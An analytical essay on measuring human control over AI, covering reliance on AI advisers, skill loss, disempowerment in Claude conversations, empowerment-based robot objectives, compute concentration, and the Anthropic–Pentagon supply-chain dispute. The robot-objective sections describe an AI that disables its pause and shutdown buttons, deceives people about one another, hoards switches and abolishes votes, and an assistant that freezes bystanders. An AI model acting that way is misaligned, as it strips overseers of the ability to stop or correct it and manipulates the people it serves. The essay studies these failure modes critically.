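Suppose an inspector measures Ruth's reliance on the day she gets the adviser, finds that it is zero and declares the adviser safe. The measurement is correct for that day, but using the adviser may increase her reliance. If each round of use closes 1 per cent of the gap between her current reliance and complete reliance, and nothing reverses it, her reliance after 100 rounds is 63 per cent. In the task example, her guaranteed value per round has then dropped from 1 to 0.37.

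Checking every message separately doesn't solve the problem. No message can shift Ruth's next action by more than her reliance at that moment, so a test that compares the shift with her current reliance always passes. Oberman proves that no limit calculated only from first-day reliance can rule out an almost total loss in every case. He does not claim that the loss is large in most cases.

A ceiling on reliance that stays in force throughout limits how much Ruth can no longer guarantee, but not how far the adviser has already steered her. In the savings example, a 5 per cent ceiling still leaves her only an 8 per cent chance of having any savings after 50 rounds of bad advice. By then she has lost 9.2 of the 10 she could have looked forward to. The earlier figure of 3.1 is lower because it is calculated from the first day and discounts later losses. Someone outside the relationship also has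 to impose the ceiling, and Oberman notes that the institutions that do this are made up of people who use AI advisers themselves.

Some evidence suggests that using an AI adviser makes people more willing to ask it again. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants sought advice from a chatbot for a week. At the end, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. With two of the three chatbot versions, they had also become less comfortable asking people. But participants were reporting how comfortable they felt, and someone who is comfortable asking for advice may still ignore it.

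### Skills that fade

The model assumes that Ruth's own abilities stay as they were at the start. If she has stopped practising, this understates her loss. Suppose her reliance is 30 per cent and her own attempts at the hard task are now worth 0.8 instead of 1. Her guaranteed value per round is then 0.56 instead of 0.7. Giving up the adviser would return her reliance to zero without restoring her skill. Oberman acknowledges this gap and says neither a ceiling on reliance nor a fresh start would close it.

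The omission matters because experiments now provide evidence of such losses. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved people's results while they had it, but they did significantly worse and gave up more often without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when AI help was available. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. This comparison is weaker evidence of causation because people chose whether to ask, and those who were struggling may have asked more.

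It is less clear how long such effects last. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that surveys linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking do not establish that anyone's skills declined. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) builds skill loss into a model and compares it with several reported cases. In one, 19 experienced endoscopists found 21 per cent fewer growths after 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopies. In another, students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower on an unassisted exam, but there was no drop among those who used a version that gave hints instead of answers. The model reproduces these declines only when a separate rate of skill loss is fitted to each case, and the rates differ by a factor of about 25, so the agreement is weak support for the model. The finding about hints is probably more useful.

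### How often people follow the advice

Oberman's paper contains no measurements of reliance, but experiments by Shaw and Nave come close to measuring it. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they gave 1,372 people in three experiments reasoning problems and the option of asking an AI, and varied whether the AI was right. In the experiment that Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes, people who consulted the AI followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was correct and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. These rates overstate reliance as Oberman defines it, because some people would have given the same answer without the AI.

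The accuracy figures in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* allow a better estimate. People answered about 46 per cent of the problems correctly without AI, 71 per cent when it was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong. If people adopt the advice with probability ε and otherwise answer as they would have alone, wrong advice lowers their accuracy from 46 to 46 × (1 − ε). This gives an ε of about 0.33 for wrong advice, and the same calculation gives 0.46 for correct advice. Having the AI available thus reduced the accuracy these people could guarantee from 46 per cent to 31, while correct advice raised their accuracy to 71. The lower estimate for wrong advice suggests that they caught some of it, which the model doesn't allow for.

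People followed advice about money much less. In the pension experiment from *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 participants chose a portfolio, received an AI recommendation and chose again. People who started further from the recommendation kept about 92 per cent of that extra distance. If everyone moved by the same proportion, each person moved less than a tenth of the way towards the recommendation, and the margin of error includes no movement.

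In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and the rest got no advice. Participants rated the AI as considerably more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but there was no statistically significant difference in donations, which averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none.

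This is good evidence that trust and reliance differ, but it doesn't show that reliance was low. When asked directly what to do, the model gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. It had adapted to the people it was advising. When advice is close to what someone already intends, following it and ignoring it lead to similar choices, so a test of reliance needs advice that differs from what the person intends.

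Together, the experiments suggest that a single figure for reliance is too simple, as Oberman himself says of his model. Ruth may follow every turn an app gives her but ignore what it says about her pension. Chin and colleagues add that a person can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one; a driver who follows every instruction, for example, may still have chosen the destination.

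### A week of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for loss of control in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They don't count deference alone or the loss of a skill, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Ruth with her kind adviser is not disempowered on this definition, although she has lost part of her guarantee.

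A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" and looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user regretting a message the AI had drafted. The rates for severe cases in the table come from Anthropic's summary.

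| Kind of potential | A severe case | How often severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | The user hands over moral judgment systematically | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The last column also includes cases graded moderate. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Severe dependence on the AI, where users seemed unable to get through the day without it, appeared in about 1 in 2,500. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40 per cent of all use.

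These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe distortion of beliefs. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The grader came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Errors also matter more when the cases being counted are rare. If the grader wrongly marked just 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of beliefs, about two thirds of the cases it found would be mistakes. Signs of actual harm, however, are probably undercounted, since a person who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

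These rates all count conversations, so they don't measure reliance in Oberman's sense, which is a share of one person's actions. Sharma and colleagues also did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. A user who calmly asks the AI about every decision, in a hundred short chats, might never trigger the grader.

Anthropic stresses in its summary that users took an active part rather than being passively manipulated. They asked for verdicts and scripts, and usually accepted them with little resistance. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings fell below average where users seemed to regret what they had done, but stayed high where users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether people have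 kept control. In the same sample, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the AI had changed, its users had changed, or different users were choosing to leave ratings.

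## A robot told to increase people's power

A measure of control can also serve as an AI system's goal. A designer might tell a robot to give people as much power as it can, hoping the robot will help them without needing to know what they want and will have no reason to take control from them. Whether this works depends on the measure, because the robot will pursue whatever the measure counts.

### How much information actions carry

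In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed measuring an agent's control by how much information its actions can carry about what happens afterwards. They called this quantity *empowerment*. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose Ruth has eight buttons, and each button always produces its own distinct result. Anyone who sees the result knows which button she pressed, which would otherwise take three yes-or-no questions to find out, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If every button produces the same result, her empowerment is zero. If she has two buttons and each produces the other's result one time in ten, it is 0.53 bits.

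In general,

empowerment = max over ways of choosing actions of I(actions; later state),

where I, the *mutual information*, is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. Because of the maximum, empowerment measures potential. As Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in their introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013), it describes how an agent could affect the world, whatever the agent actually does.

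Unlike POWER, empowerment requires no assumptions about goals, but a robot that maximises it may give people great influence over things nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case where a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and the robot decides which of two sets of controls will work.

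| Controls that work | What the person can do | Empowerment | Goals within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches that affect nothing she wants | Flip one switch or none at each step (8³ = 512 possible histories) | 9 bits | none |
| Controls for the four goals | Reach one goal at one of three steps, or reach none (13 possible histories) | 3.7 bits | all four |

A robot that maximises her empowerment chooses the useless switches.

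Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether controls do what their user expects. In an example adapted from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a machine delivers the drink Ruth asks for nine times in ten and otherwise delivers nothing. If someone swaps the wires for tea and coffee and she doesn't notice, she never gets the drink she wants. Her choice of button still carries 0.9 bits of information about the result, so her empowerment is unchanged.

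### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead count the goals a person could attain. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a slightly revised version from axioms. For each possible goal, the robot estimates the person's *capability*, which is the probability that she would reach the goal if she tried, with a discount for every step it takes. Then

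power in bits = log₂ (sum over goals of capability^ζ),

where ζ is the *reliability parameter*. The robot doesn't need to know which goal Ruth has. It does need a model of what she would do for each goal she might have, including her mistakes, her habits and what she expects of other people. It averages over the goals that those other people might have.

The table compares the measures in four simple situations. It ignores delays and treats each possible outcome as one goal.

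| Ruth's situation | Empowerment | Power if ζ = 1 | Power if ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can choose either of two outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She can choose either of two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One outcome happens whatever she does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of four outcomes happens at random, whatever she does | 0 | 0 | −2 |

In the first row, she is certain to attain either of two goals if she pursues it, so the sum is 2 and her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In the coin-toss row, she can attain each of four goals half the time. With ζ = 2, each goal counts as (1/2)² = 1/4, so the sum is 1 and her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the same as in the third row, where she has no choice.

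Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms. Power must depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are. It must rise smoothly with every capability. If two situations give Ruth the same capability for some goal, that goal must not affect which situation gives her more power. Adding a goal she cannot reach must not change her power. Together, these requirements imply that power depends on a sum with one term per goal.

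Two further axioms determine the terms. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so the terms must grow faster and faster as capability rises. Delaying every goal equally must not change how situations rank. Only capability raised to an exponent greater than 1 satisfies both. The logarithm comes from the last axiom, that power must add up across unrelated parts of life. If Ruth can choose either of two films and either of two dinners, the sums multiply to give 2 × 2 = 4 attainable combinations, and the logarithm turns this into 1 bit + 1 bit = 2 bits.

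The axioms don't fix the exact value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. With four outcomes, someone who can choose any of them has 2 bits, and someone who leaves everything to chance has −2. The requirement that ζ be above 1 is more debatable, because it treats certainty as a kind of power.

Counting goals also has the weakness that counting states has in Thorstad's Dreamland example, because forty shades of paint would count for more than two careers. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit the choice of which goals to list.

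Because the robot's model includes human error, extra options eventually reduce a person's power. Suppose Ruth is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other particular option. With ζ = 2, the menu that maximises her power has 19 options, and she picks the one she wants only 53 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham describe their robot as avoiding overwhelming people, but a menu from which people choose wrongly almost half the time seems overwhelming.

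The result about confirmation is more appealing. Suppose Ruth gives the wrong answer one time in ten and each step of delay costs 1 per cent. If the robot obeys at once, her capability is 0.891. Asking her to confirm once raises it to 0.964, and asking twice gives 0.958. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment takes no account of mistakes.

### From one person to many

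To add up power across people, Heitzig and Potham use the formula

total = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × power)),

where ξ is the *inequality parameter*. Each person contributes a number that shrinks as that person's power grows, and a smaller sum means a higher total. With ξ = 1, someone with 3 bits contributes 1/8. Two such people contribute 1/4 between them, so the total is 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, they contribute 1/32 and 1/2, and the total is about 0.91. Both pairs have six bits altogether, but the weaker person's 1/2 pulls the second total down. Unlike the Gini index, which describes only how unevenly people share power, the total also depends on how much power they have.

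The formula strongly protects a person's last choice between two options. Suppose Ruth and Sam have 1 bit each. Each contributes 1/2, so the sum is 1 and the total is 0. If the robot takes Ruth's choice away, her contribution rises to 1. Sam's contribution stays above zero however much power he receives, so the sum exceeds 1 and the total is negative. The robot therefore can't make up for Ruth's loss by giving Sam more power.

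With ξ = 1, however, this protects Ruth only against a gain by one other person. With Tom, who also has 1 bit, the sum starts at 1.5. If Ruth loses her choice while Sam and Tom rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the total goes up. According to the 2026 paper, the protection holds against k others, each starting with 1 bit, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting Ruth against gains by a million people would require a ξ of about 20, and the total would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

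The total also falls as the population grows. One person with 3 bits scores 3, two such people together score 2, and eight score 0. A robot that used the formula to compare futures with different numbers of people would therefore favour smaller populations. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise but do not resolve them.

The robot scores its actions by combining the totals from all future steps, with less weight on later steps and extra weight on periods when people have little power. It usually picks an action that scores well, but not always the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham chose this "soft" maximisation because their measure may miss something important, and a robot that pushed the score as high as possible might sacrifice it.

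### A locked door

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested their method with one robot and one person on a small grid. A locked door that the person could not open stood between her and the cell she wanted to reach. The robot was not told which cell that was, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. The program first learned how the person would act for each goal, then trained the robot to increase her power, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1.

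In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, though it received no separate reward for any of these steps. Moving aside is the most interesting step, because a robot trained only to unlock the door could have stayed in the doorway.

Still, this was an easy test. It involved only one person, so there was no inequality to reduce and the robot could not expand her choices at someone else's expense, or the reverse. Opening the door would also have increased her control on almost any measure, so a robot that maximised empowerment would probably have done the same. The experiment shows that the method can produce helpful behaviour without a known goal, but it gives little reason to prefer this formula to others.

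### When the robot gains more than the people

The formula leaves out the robot's own power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot opens boxes of switches, each of which controls some feature of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. The robot gives people the switches whose labels they can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches they can't use would delay opening the next box. If each box holds five switches and people can read two of the labels, then after ten boxes people have 20 switches and the robot has 30.

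In another version, the next box becomes available only after the robot has operated its own switches, so the robot also uses its extra power. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem, since people gain power too. But the 30 switches would matter a great deal if the robot malfunctioned or someone replaced its goal.

The formula also counts power that people have only while the robot helps them. It assumes the robot will carry out its plans, so Ruth can score highly even if she would be helpless without it. Her guaranteed value, which assumes the worst about an AI adviser, would show this dependence. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that at every step it has a small chance of breaking down or turning against people. It would then have a reason to preserve people's ability to manage without it.

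People's dependence on the robot can also give it a reason to disable its own pause button. A working button gives people an extra choice, but pausing the robot deprives them of its help. In the 2026 paper's numerical example, Ruth's power is 100 while the robot is active and 90 during a pause. The robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it on fewer than about one in eleven steps. It also disables a second button, which would destroy the robot, unless she is very unlikely to press it.

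The paper gives Ruth's power in bits, but its calculation treats 100 and 90 as numbers of attainable goals. If the robot's help really were worth 10 bits, the robot in this model would disable the pause button whenever it expected her to press it more than about once in 1,000 steps. So the more useful the robot is, the stronger its reason to stay on. This seems backwards for a safety measure, because people would most need to be able to stop a robot they depended on heavily.

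The robot may also have reason to deceive people. In another example, two people each choose whether to cooperate.

| Choices | First person's chance of reaching her goal | Second person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Neither cooperates | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A person who expects the other not to cooperate does better by cooperating, since 1/3 is more than 1/6. So if the robot convinces each person that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate. This gives a higher total than the two outcomes that correct beliefs would support, in which only one person cooperates. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own predictions.

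### Bystanders

These examples assume that the robot counts everybody. An assistant that serves one person can leave others worse off without intending to. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, its user and a bystander on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

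They estimated empowerment from how much a person's actions revealed about where that person would be three steps later. They did not search for the maximum, which Klyubin and colleagues' definition requires. An assistant *disempowered* the bystander if it left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that moved at random would have. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened.

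| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The assistant that maximised empowerment assumed the bystander would move at random when calculating the user's prospects, so it had less to gain from freezing anyone. In other layouts, an assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, or left a trapped bystander in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The last case counts as disempowerment only because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

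Most of these percentages are hard to interpret on their own. Any loss counts, however small, and if assistants were as likely to help bystanders as to hurt them, about half the layouts would show a loss. Several of the rates are close to half or well below it. The gap between 27 and 96 per cent is much better evidence, because the layouts and available actions were the same. The goal a designer gives an assistant can clearly make a large difference to people it isn't serving.

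Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of their 110 layouts, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

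A plain sum counts each bit equally no matter who has it, whereas Heitzig and Potham's total would give more weight to the person with less power. Both require the assistant to know what every bystander can do. Yang and colleagues think this may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

### What people can do only together

Another of Heitzig and Potham's axioms makes the total depend only on each person's individual power, which can leave out much of the power people have together. Suppose Ruth and Sam each have a switch for the same lamp, which lights when exactly one switch is up. If Sam sets his switch at random, Ruth's choice doesn't change the chance that the lamp will be on, so her empowerment is zero. Sam's is also zero if Ruth sets hers at random. Together they can choose whether the lamp is on, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of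 Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also notes that the single-agent definition doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents.

Heitzig and Potham's measure includes cooperation that the robot expects. If the robot's model predicts that Sam will leave his switch alone when Ruth asks, Ruth has 1 bit of power. But if the model predicts that Sam will pursue his own goals, neither person's score includes what the two could do by agreeing.

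A more serious problem is that the robot can increase a person's measured power by abolishing a vote. Suppose five people decide a yes-or-no question by majority, and the robot assumes that each is equally likely to want Yes or No. Whichever result Ruth votes for, she gets it with probability 11/16. With ζ = 2, her power is log₂ (2 × (11/16)²), or −0.08 bits. If the robot abolishes the vote and always chooses Yes, she is certain to get Yes if she wants it and can never get No, so her power rises to log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

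| Voters | Chance that a voter gets the result she wants | Her power under majority vote | Her power if the robot always chooses Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.17 | 0 |
| 5 | 69% | −0.08 | 0 |
| 101 | 54% | −0.78 | 0 |

With five or more voters, everyone's score rises when the robot takes the decision away from them. The formula gives higher scores when outcomes are more predictable, and a ruler who always makes the same decision is very predictable. The voters' other choices don't affect this comparison if they are unrelated to the vote, because power adds up across unrelated parts of life. Lowering ζ helps only up to a point. As the electorate grows, each voter's chance of getting the result she wants falls towards half, so the fixed result eventually scores higher for any ζ above 1.

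In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that could fix this. The robot would measure every group's power by the goals its members could attain together, and calculate the total from all the groups. Five voters form 31 groups. The 16 groups with a majority have 1 bit of power each, which abolishing the vote would reduce to zero. If the total treats each group as it previously treated a person, with ξ = 1, the vote scores −4.3 and the fixed result −5.0, so the robot would keep the vote.

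As with the voting indices for workflows, the number of groups makes this calculation impractical for large populations. The robot would also need to know which groups could really agree on a goal and act on it.

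## AI companies, their operators and the states that regulate them

Whether a handful of companies control AI depends on what they could do with their resources if others resisted, and on whether they could agree to do it together. People who say these companies have control can usually point to their money, chips or market share, but having those resources doesn't by itself establish control.

### Defining and scoring concentration

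Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for extreme concentration of power: AI helps an actor gain power, the actor disempowers most people, and the result is entrenched. Most published figures concern only part of the first condition. Stead and Hobbs list several ways AI could give an actor an advantage, including better models, more hardware and a better position from which to profit. A developer could let everybody use its AI and still capture nearly all the economic gains, so wide access is poor evidence that power is widely spread.

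Under this definition, a company that could disempower most people but never does so has not produced an extreme concentration of power. Pettit would object that people who depend on a company's restraint are already unfree. Measuring concentration by Stead and Hobbs's definition requires evidence of what an actor has done, rather than of what it could do, as Pettit's view would require.

The AI Power Disparity Index is a proposed way to track how power shifts among groups such as technology companies, academia and civil society. It covers only power over others. For each relationship in which one actor has power over another, it would record the first actor's resources (the *bases* of its power), the *means* by which it uses them, the *scope* (which of the other's actions it can affect) and the *degree* (how far it changes the probability of those actions). The underlying model also includes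 what the first actor gives up to exert influence and what the other loses by refusing.

No company, operator or state has a score yet. The proposal covers the theory, the first of ten steps in a standard handbook for building such indices. It suggests that a panel of experts agree on the indicators over several anonymous rounds of questions. The experts' choice of weights could decide the ranking. Suppose a company scores 0.9 for resources and 0.2 for degree, and a regulator scores 0.3 and 0.7. If resources have three quarters of the weight, the company leads by 0.73 to 0.40. If they have one quarter, the regulator leads by 0.60 to 0.38. Resources are also a cause of influence, so adding the two counts some power twice. Publishing the components separately would be more useful.

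### Who holds the chips

Computing power is the easiest of these resources to count. Epoch AI, a research institute, converts different chips into equivalent numbers of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about a quarter of the world total and all Chinese companies together just over 5 per cent. (Stead and Hobbs attribute more than two thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone. Epoch AI reaches a similar figure only by adding Meta and Oracle.)

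These figures describe owners, who are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so Epoch AI attributes those chips to the cloud companies that supply them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers was using in December 2025. The table adds the main suppliers listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

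| Developer | Millions of H100 equivalents used | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | mostly its own |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. According to Epoch AI, all five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent. The figures are also a year old, and the industry is growing fast. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

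### From a share to control

Suppose three cloud companies own all the chips that AI developers can rent, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A developer asks all three for capacity.

| Share of all chips the developer needs | Smallest groups that can stop it |
|---|---|
| 15% | all three companies together |
| 60% | the largest company, or the other two together |
| 90% | any one company |

The shares are the same in every row, but the smallest company has no veto in the first two rows and a complete veto in the third. Voting weight was also a poor guide to voting power in the Council of 1958. Here the developer's needs replace the voting rule, and those needs change whenever someone finds a cheaper way to train a model.

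A seller can lose its veto entirely when buyers have substitutes. When the United States tightened controls on one of Nvidia's chips, official exports to China paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there. This comparison uses the chips' rated speeds, which may overstate Huawei's lead. Even so, a seller that can withhold the best chip has less control over a buyer who can get a fairly good one elsewhere.

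Control also depends on what a holder can withhold and how easily others can replace what it withholds, neither of which a table of ownership shows. A cloud company can refuse to rent out its chips, but its tenants normally decide what to train on them. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from Google, whose own AI developer competes with Anthropic. How much Google could hurt Anthropic by withdrawing depends on the contract and on how fast Amazon or another supplier could fill the gap. SpaceX has begun renting capacity to Anthropic too, which should weaken Amazon's and Google's control over it.

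Finally, a combined share of 71 per cent describes a group's control only if its members can act as a group. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. The condition in quotation marks excludes what Barry called luck. They think control requires four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
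- a working loop of observing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

A single company can often meet these conditions, but five competitors would find it harder. If they agreed to refuse a customer, each could profit by renting to that customer anyway, so they would need some way to detect cheating. Google's one-quarter share may therefore give it more usable control than the five companies' combined 71 per cent gives them as a group.

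Chin and colleagues also argue that disruption alone can make people lose control, even if AI gains none. A chart of shares cannot show such a loss, because the shares still add up to 100 per cent.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 an AI company and its government customer each tried to limit what the other could do. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). It refused to let its model Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use". When Anthropic would not agree, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

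Anthropic and the Pentagon each had a veto over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Anthropic could keep Claude out of the two disputed uses, but it could not stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with another supplier's model or without one. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic drop its terms, but it could refuse to use Claude, both in its own work and in work that contractors did for it, so its veto was broader than Anthropic's.

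The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to the decision by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person may sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation, whatever the motive.

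The word "may" makes this partly an argument about possible conduct. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's legal analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also relied on actual conduct. Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation already under way. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

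The refusals are weak evidence of a sabotage risk, since Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and later resolved the problems. The disagreement over the operation is stronger evidence for the government. Li and Dennis's measure counts only unexpected losses, and a commander who knows that Claude will refuse a task can plan around the refusal. But if nobody is sure what Claude will refuse, it might refuse at the worst moment, and the loss could be large.

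If the ability to let a customer down were enough to make a supplier a risk, almost every supplier would be one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company if it threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills. A worst-case test would treat both the same as a saboteur, just as it gave France and Luxembourg the same list of powers. Distinguishing these companies from a saboteur requires evidence about what each supplier is likely to do, or at least about how much damage it could cause before the customer found a replacement.

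Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the majority had read the statute too broadly. In her view, Congress was worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She also said the ruling gives the government power over contractors, who must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the ruling as a limit on companies' power over the military, because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

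A federal court in California had already ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, in a case about a parallel designation under a different statute. That statute requires the threat to come from "an adversary", and Judge Rita Lin found that it did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The D.C. Circuit instead held that the designation it reviewed was a response to the failed negotiations.

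Anthropic's win in California was not enough to prevent its exclusion, because the government had two legal routes and Anthropic had to block both. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

Stead and Hobbs call this dispute a warning shot about the concentration of power. The warning could be about a company that can decide what an army's software will do, or about a government that can punish a supplier for setting limits. Which is more worrying depends on how easily each side could replace the other. The Pentagon loses little from Anthropic's veto if several equally good models are available without the restrictions, and Anthropic loses less from being excluded if it has many other customers.

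### Rented chips in other countries

In November 2026 the US government claimed a veto over the use of chips already abroad and owned by foreign companies. It had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on such chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers as data centres there served Chinese customers.

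The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

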